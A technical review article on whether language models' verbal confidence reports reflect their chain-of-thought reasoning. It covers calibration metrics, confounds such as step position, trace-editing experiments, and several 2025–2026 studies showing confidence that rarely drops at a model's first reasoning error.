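**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures how far the stated confidence is from the observed success rate. It sorts the reports into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

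Of the six steps at 90%, five are on track, or 83.3%. Of the four at 60%, two are on track, or 50%. So

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.067 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.08$$

or 8 points. The result can depend on the grouping. If half the steps in a large set had 90% confidence, half had 50%, and 70% of each half were correct, two groups would give an ECE of 20 points and a single group would give zero.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the step is on track and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better:

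$$\frac{5(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 2(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.19$$

Overall, 70% of the steps were on track, so reporting 70% every time would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The scores in the table are barely better than that.

**AUROC** compares every on-track step with every off-track step, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs in the table. The on-track step has higher confidence in ten pairs, equal confidence in nine, and lower confidence in two. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 14.5/21, or 69%.

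Suppose a model writes 95% after every step. On easy problems where 95% of the steps are valid, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.0475, which looks excellent. But its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because valid and invalid steps all get the same confidence. On harder problems where 60% of the steps are valid, its ECE rises to 35 points and its AUROC stays at 0.5. The good Brier score also came from the easy problems' high success rate, since reporting that rate after every step gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

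AUROC has the opposite weakness because it ignores the scale of the confidences. If every confidence in the table were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 69%, although 9% and 6% would be very poor estimates. Studies such as that of Xi and colleagues therefore report all three measures.

### Position, question and repeated measurements

The 69% in the table is also misleading. Both attempts have the same confidence at every step, so a reader can't use it to tell A from B. The score is better than chance only because confidence drops after step 3 and later steps are more often off track. Using the step number alone, and treating each step as riskier than the one before, gives a higher AUROC of 79%.

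This problem arises whenever researchers label every step from the first error onward as off track. In Theron's data, the step number alone had an AUROC of 69% to 74%, depending on the model. He therefore calculated AUROC separately at each position and averaged the results, giving more weight to positions with more steps. In the table, this method gives 50% at steps 3, 4 and 5, and it excludes steps 1 and 2 because nothing is off track there.

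Labelling every step after the error as off track can also penalize accurate step confidence, since a later step can be valid in itself. These labels make a low AUROC for step confidence hard to interpret unless the researcher also examines the first wrong step separately.

Sentence 212 of one long trace has little in common with sentence 212 of another, so researchers would have to compare broader stretches. Length alone is also a clue to whether a solution contains an error. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, solutions with an error averaged 8.6 steps and those without averaged 7.4. *U-Space* (2026) identifies length as a further difficulty in evaluating uncertainty on reasoning traces, and looks for a signal that still predicts errors after accounting for length.

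Differences between questions can inflate AUROC in the same way. Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard one ten times each, and gets nine attempts right on the easy question and one on the hard question. It reports 90% confidence on every easy attempt and 20% on every hard one. The overall AUROC is 90%, but the AUROC within each question is 50% because all the reports are identical. These reports could help a user decide which questions to check, but they couldn't help the user choose between attempts at the same question.

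Xi and colleagues found a milder version of this in two reasoning models answering factual questions. Within questions, a probe's AUROC was about 65% in one model and 64% in the other, 7 to 24 points below its overall AUROC, depending on the dataset.

Theron controlled for both position and problem by comparing each error with the same step in a correct attempt at the same problem. If on-track confidence falls from 96% to 93% at a wrong step 4, and from 96% to 94% at step 4 of the correct attempt, only one point of the three-point drop can be due to the error.

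Researchers must also avoid treating the steps of one trace as independent observations. If 100 traces have six steps each, and measurements from the same trace have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5. The 600 steps then contain about as much information as 171 independent ones. Several attempts at the same problem are not independent either.

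The usual remedy is to resample by problem. A program draws whole problems at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all their attempts and steps, and recalculates the score. Theron did this 10,000 times to get each margin of error. Grouping by problem can change a conclusion. The p-value for one small difference in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.012, below the conventional threshold of 0.05, when he treated each pair of traces as separate, but 0.059 when he first averaged the pairs by problem.

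A classifier trained on confidence data also needs to be tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, sampled 128 traces per question and put all the traces for each question in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier could have learned to recognise particular questions.

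### Do the numbers fit together?

One test that needs no labels is to check whether on-track confidence equals the product of the step confidences. After five steps at 95% each, on-track confidence should be about 77%, so a model that still reports 95% is about 18 points too high.

That verdict depends on how the model interpreted the question. The product rule assumes that each step's confidence is conditional on the earlier steps being valid, but Theron asked how likely each step was to be correct "taken on its own". On that reading, the errors could overlap. If every possible error came from one misreading of the problem, the steps would be either all right or all wrong, and an on-track confidence of 95% would be coherent. Five steps at 95% are consistent with any on-track confidence from 75%, if the errors never overlap, to 95%, if they always do.

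As Theron points out, on-track confidence still can't exceed the lowest step confidence so far, because a whole chain can't be more likely to be correct than its least likely step. A model that breaks this looser rule is inconsistent on either reading. But a model that reports 100% confidence throughout passes both tests, even if half its steps are wrong.

### The shape of the whole series

Other tests measure how the numbers change over the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarises each series with five features: its early, middle and late averages, the slope of a fitted straight line, and r², which measures how closely the series follows that line. In the invented train trace, confidence rose from 85% to 99% although the answer was wrong. The slope is 2.9 points per sentence and r² is 0.98, which means the rise was almost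 perfectly steady.

The study measured uncertainty at every token from the model's probabilities and gradients (how much a small change in the model's parameters would change a probability), rather than from stated confidence. It did this both for the next token and for the eventual answer, then trained classifiers to predict from these features whether the final answer was right. Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, some of them reasoning models, the simpler type of classifier had an AUROC of 73% to 81% on grade-school mathematics and 52% to 80% on logic puzzles.

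It is less clear which shape is a warning sign. Uncertainty followed a straighter line in correct traces for Llama 3.1, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but in incorrect traces for the reasoning models, so a rule learned from one model may fail on another. The paper is also inconsistent about slope. Its abstract associates a steeper decline in uncertainty with correct traces, while its discussion associates a steeper slope with incorrect ones.

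Liu, Liu and Ran found that, among short windows of token confidence in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, those near the end of the trace predicted the outcome best. This signal may help choose between finished answers, but it comes too late to locate an early mistake. Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of 80% on grade-school problems using only the first 300 tokens, although that could be most of a short solution.

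A dip is a simpler feature. Theron counted one whenever on-track confidence fell by at least 10 points at the first wrong step. He also counted dips at the same step in correct attempts, because dips that are equally common in both don't indicate an error. A fixed threshold can miss smaller changes.

In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) instead wrote rules for the series in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how a quantity should behave over time. Each rule yields a robustness score, the margin by which the series meets or breaks the rule. For confidences of 85%, 70%, 55%, 75% and 90%, the rule "confidence always stays at or above 60%" has a robustness of −5 points, because the lowest value is 55%. The rule "confidence reaches 80% at some point after step 3" has a robustness of +10 points, because the highest value after that step is 90%.

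Mao and colleagues also adjusted the series to make it smoother or to keep it moving in one direction, and they report that this improved calibration. But smoothing makes errors harder to locate. Averaging the 55% with its two neighbours turns it into 67%, which removes the dip, so the series then passes the first rule.

Confidence can reasonably rise and fall over a chain of thought. Confidence in the final answer can fall when the model finds a mistake and recover when it fixes it. Confidence that the reasoning is on track can rise if the model successfully rechecks an earlier step.

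### Changing the trace to see what follows

All these tests measure association. To find out whether the reasoning affects the confidence, or the confidence affects the reasoning, a researcher has to change one and see what happens to the other.

The simplest test is to delete a step from the reasoning and measure the reported confidence again. If confidence stays the same, the report may not depend on that step, or a later sentence may repeat its content. If confidence falls, the cause may be the missing content or the shorter trace. Deleting a filler sentence of the same length instead helps to separate these two explanations.

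Replacing text keeps the length roughly constant. In the train problem, a researcher could stop the trace after sentence 2, measure the model's confidence, and measure it again with sentence 2 corrected to "That is 2 hours 30 minutes, so the first leg ends at 12:10." Sentence 3 should be left out because its 12:45 departure would make the corrected trace contradict itself, and confidence might fall for that reason.

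The model also didn't write the replacement step, so unfamiliar wording could affect its confidence whether or not the step is right. A paraphrase that keeps the error can serve as a control. If confidence rises for the correction but not for the paraphrase, the rise depends on what the step claims. Even then, the model has only responded to an error in text it was given, which may be easier than noticing one while writing.

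Masking leaves the text in place but stops the model from attending to part of it, so position and length don't change. But later hidden states may already contain information from the masked step. Unless the researcher recomputes them under the mask, the model can still use that information indirectly, and an unchanged report wouldn't show that the step was irrelevant.

Inserting a number tests the other direction, whether the report affects the reasoning. In Theron's test with altered tags, the 95%, 50% and 10% versions had the same format, so any difference in what followed had to come from the values. He also continued the traces with their original tags, because a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. These continuations reached the right answer 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the model, which is the baseline for judging any repair.

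This experiment can show that a low number makes the model reconsider, but not that the model would write a low number when it should reconsider. Theron also changed step confidence and on-track confidence together, so we can't tell from his results which of the two had the effect.

Steering changes the hidden states directly. A researcher finds a direction that differs between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, adds a vector along it while the model runs, and checks whether the report changes. If it does, that direction can influence the report. But the vector might simply make high digits more likely, or change the answer itself, so the researcher also has to check the model's accuracy and its answers to unrelated questions that call for a number. Adding a random vector of the same size shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. Even if the result holds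 up, the model may not rely on that direction without steering, and a large enough vector can produce hidden states that never occur in ordinary use.

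## Does reported confidence respond to the reasoning before it?

A model could report sensible confidence without using its reasoning. If it could tell from the question alone that it would probably fail, it could report 40% both before and after reasoning, and be well calibrated both times. To test whether reported confidence depends on the reasoning, researchers let the model reason for longer, or change what the reasoning contains, and check whether the confidence changes.

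In text-only reasoning models, confidence usually gets more accurate with some reasoning, and editing the reasoning trace changes the confidence. In small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, editing the trace often has little effect on confidence.

### Better confidence after reasoning

Yoon and colleagues make the broadest case that reasoning improves reported confidence. They compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two hard multiple-choice benchmarks. After reasoning, the model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "Almost no chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%).

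In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better than its non-reasoning counterpart on every measure. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 4.2 points, compared with 12.9 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although both got about 72% of the questions right. The instruction-tuned model chose one of the top two confidence bands more than 80% of the time. The improvement doesn't depend on getting more answers right. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart, but its ECE was 3.7 points lower and its AUROC 7.8 points higher.

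The count of 33 slightly overstates the reasoning models' advantage. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical results to three decimal places on all six sets, so one of them probably has the other's numbers by mistake. The count also leaves out ECE for the four multiple-choice sets, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a worse ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, at 10.5 points against 9.4. The overall pattern holds despite both problems. For example, Qwen3 also did better with its thinking mode on in a separate run, where the bands had names but no percentages. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 7.9 points with thinking and 16.9 without.

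In all three exceptions, the instruction-tuned model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, because a model whose answer isn't among the options has a strong hint that it made a mistake. The instruction-tuned models tended to pick the closest option then and report 85% confidence instead of their usual 95%, which was enough to rank their answers fairly well.

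They also asked the models for an answer and a confidence at eleven points along each trace, using only the recall questions. In the four reasoning models they tested, calibration and AUROC improved steadily along the trace, except for Qwen3's ECE. The instruction-tuned models mostly showed no trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before any reasoning and worse by the end.

The significance tests for these trends treat the eleven points as independent, but the points come from the same questions and from overlapping pieces of the same traces, so the p-values are too low. All four models improved, which is better evidence than any of the individual tests.

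### Taking parts of the trace away

Confidence reports could improve along the trace because of something other than its content, such as its length. To test this, Yoon and colleagues took R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's finished traces, removed one element at a time, and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. They used GPT-4.1 to make the two more difficult removals and checked 100 examples of each by hand.

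| Trace the model saw | TriviaQA: ECE (points) | TriviaQA: AUROC (%) | NonambigQA: ECE (points) | NonambigQA: AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 78.2 | 19.5 | 74.9 |
| Without the explicit reasoning about confidence | 6.3 | 76.3 | 18.7 | 71.8 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 10.9 | 83.7 | 26.2 | 78.4 |
| Without detours and backtracking | 16.1 | 73.4 | 34.1 | 72.8 |
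| No trace | 15.0 | 68.9 | 35.9 | 61.8 |

Removing detours and backtracking from the reasoning trace worsened calibration the most. For example, one question was which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest honour. In the original trace, the model suggests Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark. The edited trace goes straight from the order's association with the Danish royal family to the answer, Denmark. With traces edited this way, the model's ECE was about as high as with no trace.

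Removing the part where the model assesses its own confidence made much less difference. The reported confidence seems to depend more on how the model worked through the question than on what it wrote about how sure it was.

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its reported confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. On TriviaQA it nearly always reported 95% or 65%, and it was generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. So the hedges made its reported confidence more realistic without helping it tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

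This experiment is the best evidence here that reported confidence depends on the trace. The questions stayed the same, and removing the detours changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the rise in ECE came almost entirely from changes in reported confidence.

This doesn't show that the model was checking its reasoning, though. The edited traces were shorter and more one-sided, because they contained only material that supported the final answer, and the experiment didn't compare them with traces that had lost the same amount of other text. The model could also rank its answers fairly well without a trace. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 69% with no trace, 73% with the one-sided trace and 78% with the full trace.

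Instruction-tuned models can get some of the same benefit. When Yoon and colleagues gave them three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces as examples, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points, and its AUROC rose from 63% to 80%. The other two models improved less, with ECE falling from 13.5 to 9.1 points and from 11.8 to 9.6. This suggests that the way a model reasons affects its confidence reports, not just the training that produces that reasoning.

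### Can another model read the confidence from the trace?

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested the same reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on 270 open-ended questions of factual recall and mathematics. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting off the trace at a token limit or adding "Wait," if the model tried to finish early.

With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 56%. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, this rose to 80%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 66% to 84%, while accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%). On mathematics, AUROC rose from 59% to 73%, but accuracy also roughly doubled, from 27% to 56%.

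Podolak and Verma concluded that the model has no internal sense of confidence that it can simply report. In their view, it has to write out the possible answers first, and the final number summarises how they compared. If so, another model should be able to work out a similar number from the trace. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini:

1. GPT-4o-mini read the whole trace and listed the candidate answers.
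2. It then predicted which one R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would choose, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each candidate.
3. They calculated the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when one candidate dominates and high when several are plausible:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

At 3,400 tokens, this entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 84%, compared with 85% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's own stated confidence. So by the end of a long trace, the text contains about as much information about whether the answer is right as the stated confidence does.

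The two scores often ranked the questions differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.57. The setup may also have helped GPT-4o-mini. The researchers prompted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the paper's sample trace includes the sentence "My confidence is high". GPT-4o-mini could have relied on remarks like that instead of comparing the candidates. The researchers also added the correct answer to the list of candidates. If the trace had missed it, GPT-4o-mini had an extra plausible option, which could have raised the entropy on just those questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got wrong.

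The evidence doesn't establish that the model has no internal sense of confidence. An AUROC of 66% on factual questions without reasoning is low but better than chance. A model might also have information in its hidden states that its reported confidence doesn't reflect.

### When more reasoning brings more overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, whose abstract states that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". They tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

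On average, though, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. The conclusion in the abstract comes from harder cases. One is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had answered them wrongly at least once. The models got fewer than 40% of these right, and more effort raised accuracy slightly but raised ECE by much more.

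The other case is questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the average confidence. With more reasoning, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, which means both models became more confident in answers that were still wrong.

This is a problem for anyone relying on the reported confidence, but it doesn't show whether reasoning makes confidence less informative. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right, and more reasoning raises its average confidence from 75% to 95% on right answers and from 70% to 80% on wrong ones. Its average overconfidence grows from 32 to 46 points, but the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also grows, from 5 points to 15. Mei and colleagues selected questions with no right answers, so this part of their analysis can't distinguish such a case from one where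 confidence rose equally on right and wrong answers.

They also had a model read a finished trace in a new session and report its confidence in the answer. In one chemistry example, o3-mini had given a wrong answer with 95% confidence. A neutral request to assess the trace produced 95% again. A request to find the flaws in it produced 75%, or 80% when the earlier confidence was left out. Claude, which had given a different wrong answer with 90% confidence, reported 95% in all three cases.

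The trace was the same each time, so o3-mini's lower numbers came from the wording of the request or from chance variation between runs. On the three harder datasets, asking the models to look for flaws made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated but made Claude more overconfident. A model's confidence in a trace can therefore depend a lot on what the researcher asks it to look for.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* proposes that overconfidence grows because a language model may settle on a hypothesis in its first few tokens, which makes each later token likely to fit that hypothesis. A longer trace then contains more support for the hypothesis, and if reported confidence follows that support, it will rise even when the hypothesis is wrong. This result is derived from a simplified model that assumes early commitment, so it doesn't show that real language models behave this way.

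Its experiment tested the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, prompting it for four different amounts of reasoning. Average confidence in the table below is the sum of the accuracy and overconfidence the paper reports.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 25 points |
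| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 34 points |
| Several approaches, with checks | 74% | 98% | 25 points |

These results weakly support the paper's title. Overconfidence was greatest with no reasoning and about half as large with the most reasoning. It rose between the second and third rows, but each row is based on only about 40 to 50 usable replies, so an 8-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Only 574 of 1,368 replies could be scored across the whole study, which also included a larger Llama model without reasoning.

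The paper bases its argument on expected calibration error (ECE), which it reports as between 1 and 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Those figures can't be right, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. The data do show that the model reports between 95% and 99% confidence however much it reasons, which leaves almost no room for its reported confidence to change in response to anything.

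### The probability of the eventual answer

In long traces, the probability of the answer's own tokens can be a misleading measure of confidence, though some researchers use it. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer as vision-language models reasoned towards it. The probability rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

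They attribute this to what they call implicit answer conditioning, in which a trace that already names an answer makes that answer easy to predict, whether or not it is correct.

One experiment tested whether a model's answer probabilities become less informative after reasoning because the trace already contains the answer. It used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. Every mention of the eventual answer in the model's traces was replaced with a mask, and the probability of that answer was recalculated. The prediction rejection ratio measured how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The ratio was 0.50 without any reasoning, 0.14 with the original traces and 0.48 with the masked ones. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much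 of the drop after reasoning therefore came from the model having already written its answer in the trace.

Reasoning did not, however, systematically raise reported confidence, which Welch and colleagues measured by asking the models whether their answer was correct and taking the probability of "yes". Reported confidence was also almost unrelated to how often the trace mentioned the answer. One possible reason is that the model may not have seen the trace when asked, since the context in the formula for this measure consists of the question, the image and the answer.

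Reasoning also had mixed effects on how well this number ranked the answers. Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason raised the rejection ratio from 0.47 to 0.56 on visual mathematics but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.31 on identifying pet breeds. On all four datasets, the reasoning-trained version did worse than the instruction-tuned version did without reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite in text-only models.

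### Replacing, masking and hesitating

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, argue most directly that reported confidence doesn't respond to the trace. They tested Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a vision-language model that wasn't trained as a reasoning model but wrote a trace when prompted. They also tested VL-Calibration, a version that other researchers had trained to report better-calibrated confidence, with separate scores for visual perception and reasoning. Both models report confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

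They first divided each trace into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. They then replaced one part with a different version, kept the others the same, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the eleven possible scores. Their measure of the change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They counted anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. For the 4-billion-parameter models on four sets of visual mathematics problems, the share of replacements that caused almost no change was:

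| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

More than half the time, the base model's confidence hardly changed when it was given a different answer to assess. But replacing the reasoning changed the probabilities in about four cases out of five, so the reasoning did affect the model's output.

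It's hard to say how large those changes were, because the divergence treats the scores as unrelated categories. If a model moves all of its probability from 9 to 8, the divergence is 1, the same as if it had moved it all from 9 to 0. If a model first gives a probability of 0.9 to a score of 8 and 0.1 to a score of 9, then 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.15, which is above the threshold, but the expected score rises only from 8.1 to 8.5. The divergence also doesn't show whether confidence moved in the right direction.

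In the second test, Yang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its trace. Confidence fell slightly as they masked more of the trace, then rose when they masked all of it. They take this to mean that the models produce a number without really using the trace. However, compared with leaving the full trace visible, masking all of it still lowered the base model's confidence by an average of 4 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and 8 points at 8 billion. Models also never get a fully masked trace in normal use, so the rise at the end may be weak evidence of how they usually arrive at a number.

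The third test used the model's hesitation markers, such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck". These appeared in 904 of the base model's 4,025 traces (22%) and in 57% of VL-Calibration's. The researchers cut the trace just before each marker and again at the end of the sentence. At both points, they asked for a confidence in the answer that the model eventually gave. They calculated the expected score from the probabilities of the digits and rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

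The base model's confidence moved by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of readings, compared with 49.0% for VL-Calibration. Neither model's confidence tended to fall after a hesitation. In one trace, the base model hesitated six times, gave a wrong answer and reported a confidence of 9 out of 10.

The small size of the changes is more informative than the lack of a consistent fall. "Wait, let me recheck" adds no new evidence until the model has done the recheck, which may take several sentences, and the second reading came before that. The direction of the change also depends on what the hesitation is about. Suppose a model wrote "Wait, 2.5 hours is 2 hours 30 minutes" in the earlier train problem and went on to give the right answer, 12:55. Its confidence in 12:55 should rise at that point, because it has just corrected a mistake that would have led to a different answer. If some hesitations correct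 mistakes and others interrupt good reasoning, the changes could cancel out on average even if each was appropriate.

### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

ECE and AUROC compare confidence with the final answer, so they can't show whether a model used its trace. Yang and colleagues propose the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) to measure this. Both versions use μ, the same expected score as in the hesitation test.

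TGS-self is the average difference between the model's confidence when it can see its own trace, τ, and when the whole trace is masked:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{masked}})\right]$$

TGS-pair is the average difference in confidence between a good trace and one with a single error. For errors in the reasoning, the model sees the same image description and the same answer both times, once with sound reasoning and once with flawed reasoning:

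$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{reas}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_{\text{sound}} - \mu_{\text{flawed}}\right]$$

Matching scores cover errors in the image description and in the answer, and the overall score is the average of the three. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the good traces from the correct answers to questions in ten benchmarks. A smaller model inserted the errors in the descriptions and the reasoning, for example by changing a count or reversing a comparison, and a simple rule changed the answers. The reasoning errors left the final answer unchanged, so a model that used only the answer would score zero on them.

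Calibration training had very different effects on the two kinds of measure:

| Average over ten benchmarks | 4B, base | 4B, after training | 8B, base | 8B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (points) | 43.2 | 11.6 | 40.2 | 8.1 |
| AUROC (%) | 53.7 | 76.4 | 56.1 | 76.8 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

After training, the models' confidence predicted correct answers much better, but the models were no better at distinguishing good traces from flawed ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could produce this result by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. That would improve ECE, and also AUROC over a mixture of easy and hard questions, without the model checking its reasoning.

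The TGS-pair results support this explanation. A single error lowered confidence by only about 5 to 8 percentage points on average, and in the 8-billion-parameter models most of that decrease came from errors in the answer. But the scores were positive on every benchmark, so the models responded a little. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the score also fell only slightly after training, and it rose on three of the ten benchmarks.

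TGS-self is much harder to interpret. It is positive only if seeing the trace raises confidence on average, but a model that used its trace well would sometimes lower its confidence. Suppose a model reports 60% with the trace masked, 80% after a sound trace and 40% after a flawed one. If half its traces are flawed, its TGS-self is zero, even though its reported confidence depends entirely on the quality of the trace. The negative scores after training could therefore mean that a badly overconfident model learned to lower its confidence when its trace looked doubtful, so they don't show that training made the models ignore their reasoning.

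### Why the studies disagree

Task difficulty fits the results better than task type does. Podolak and Verma saw improvements in both recall and mathematics. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both test recall, yet reasoning improved calibration on TriviaQA and worsened it on SimpleQA. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right, while the models in the study by Mei and colleagues got under 40% on SimpleQA. If a model hasn't learned a fact, more reasoning can't produce evidence for it, but it can produce more text in favour of a guess.

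The studies also compare different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues, like Podolak and Verma, mainly compared reasoning with little or none, whereas Mei and colleagues compared some reasoning with more. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait,", calibration didn't reliably improve further. Podolak and Verma saw most of the improvement within the first 500 tokens. These results are compatible if the first few hundred tokens help a lot and later ones help little, or even do harm on questions the model can't answer.

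Measured calibration depends heavily on how researchers ask for confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability instead of one of ten bands, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 4.2 to 18.4 points. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models they tested this way had a slightly or clearly higher ECE than their instruction-tuned counterparts, though all four still had a higher AUROC. So reasoning models rank their answers better under both formats, but their advantage in calibration depends partly on the bands. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, which may partly explain why they found so much overconfidence.

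Model size can't explain the whole disagreement, because Mei and colleagues found growing overconfidence in commercial models and Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models increased with size. The evidence within the vision-language models is mixed. Both TGS measures were higher in the 8-billion-parameter base model than in the smaller one. But replacing the image description left confidence almost unchanged in 64% to 73% of cases for the larger model, compared with about 40% for the smaller one.

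The effect of images is harder to judge because the models in the vision-language study by Yang and colleagues differed from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in several other ways. They were smaller, they weren't trained as reasoning models, and the base versions had AUROCs of only 54% and 56%, so their confidence contained little information. Images are probably not the whole explanation, because swapping the answer also left confidence almost unchanged in *ADVICE* (2026), an earlier study of text-only models that Yang and colleagues cite.

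Removing detours changed R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's confidence a lot, while inserting an error changed the vision-language models' confidence only a little, and the reason for this difference is still unexplained. It may be due to the models, but the two edits also test different things. Removing the detours hides that other answers were plausible, while inserting an error makes one step wrong and leaves the rest of the argument looking the same. If a model based its confidence on how many alternatives it had considered and not on whether its steps were valid, the first edit would change its confidence a lot and the second only a little. Making both edits to the same model's traces would test this explanation.

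## Does reported confidence fall when a step is wrong?

A model may respond differently to an error that researchers insert into its trace than to one it makes itself. In October 2026, Theron published the most direct test so far of models' own errors, and found that the confidence scores his models wrote hardly ever fell at their first wrong step.

### The numbers at the first error

Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters), all ordinary instruction-tuned models, made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. MATH-500 contains competition problems, from which Theron dropped the easiest and hardest levels.

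Each model tried each problem eight times. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so he could compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. That left 3,873 traces, and his judge model found an error in 2,017 of them.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
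| On-track confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track confidence in error-free traces | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| On-track confidence falls 10 points or more at the first error | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| The same fall at the same step of a correct attempt | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of on-track confidence within each step position | 53.7% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 50.0% |

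(The two rows on falls leave out errors in step 1, which have no earlier number to fall from.)

Reported confidence did not fall by ten points at more than 91% of Llama's errors and more than 98% of the other models' errors. The step number alone ranked the steps better than the confidence reports did, with a pooled AUROC of about 70%. The lowest on-track confidence in a trace also poorly predicted whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 51% to 55%.

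Llama's reported confidence contained a faint signal. A large drop was about twice as common at a wrong step as at the same step of a correct attempt. The average difference was only 1.2 points, but it was consistent enough across problems that it was probably not due to chance. Phi-4 reported 100% confidence at almost every step, so its AUROC could hardly be far from 50%.

The judge sometimes missed the exact step, but this did not hide a drop in confidence one step earlier or later. Llama's on-track confidence averaged 97.9% one step before the labelled error, 97.2% at it and 97.2% one step after. Qwen's averages were 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.0%.

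### No compounding and no rebound

On-track confidence should usually fall below step confidence as the number of steps grows. At the first error in these traces, the two differed by at most half a point on average, so the models seem to have reported nearly the same number for both.

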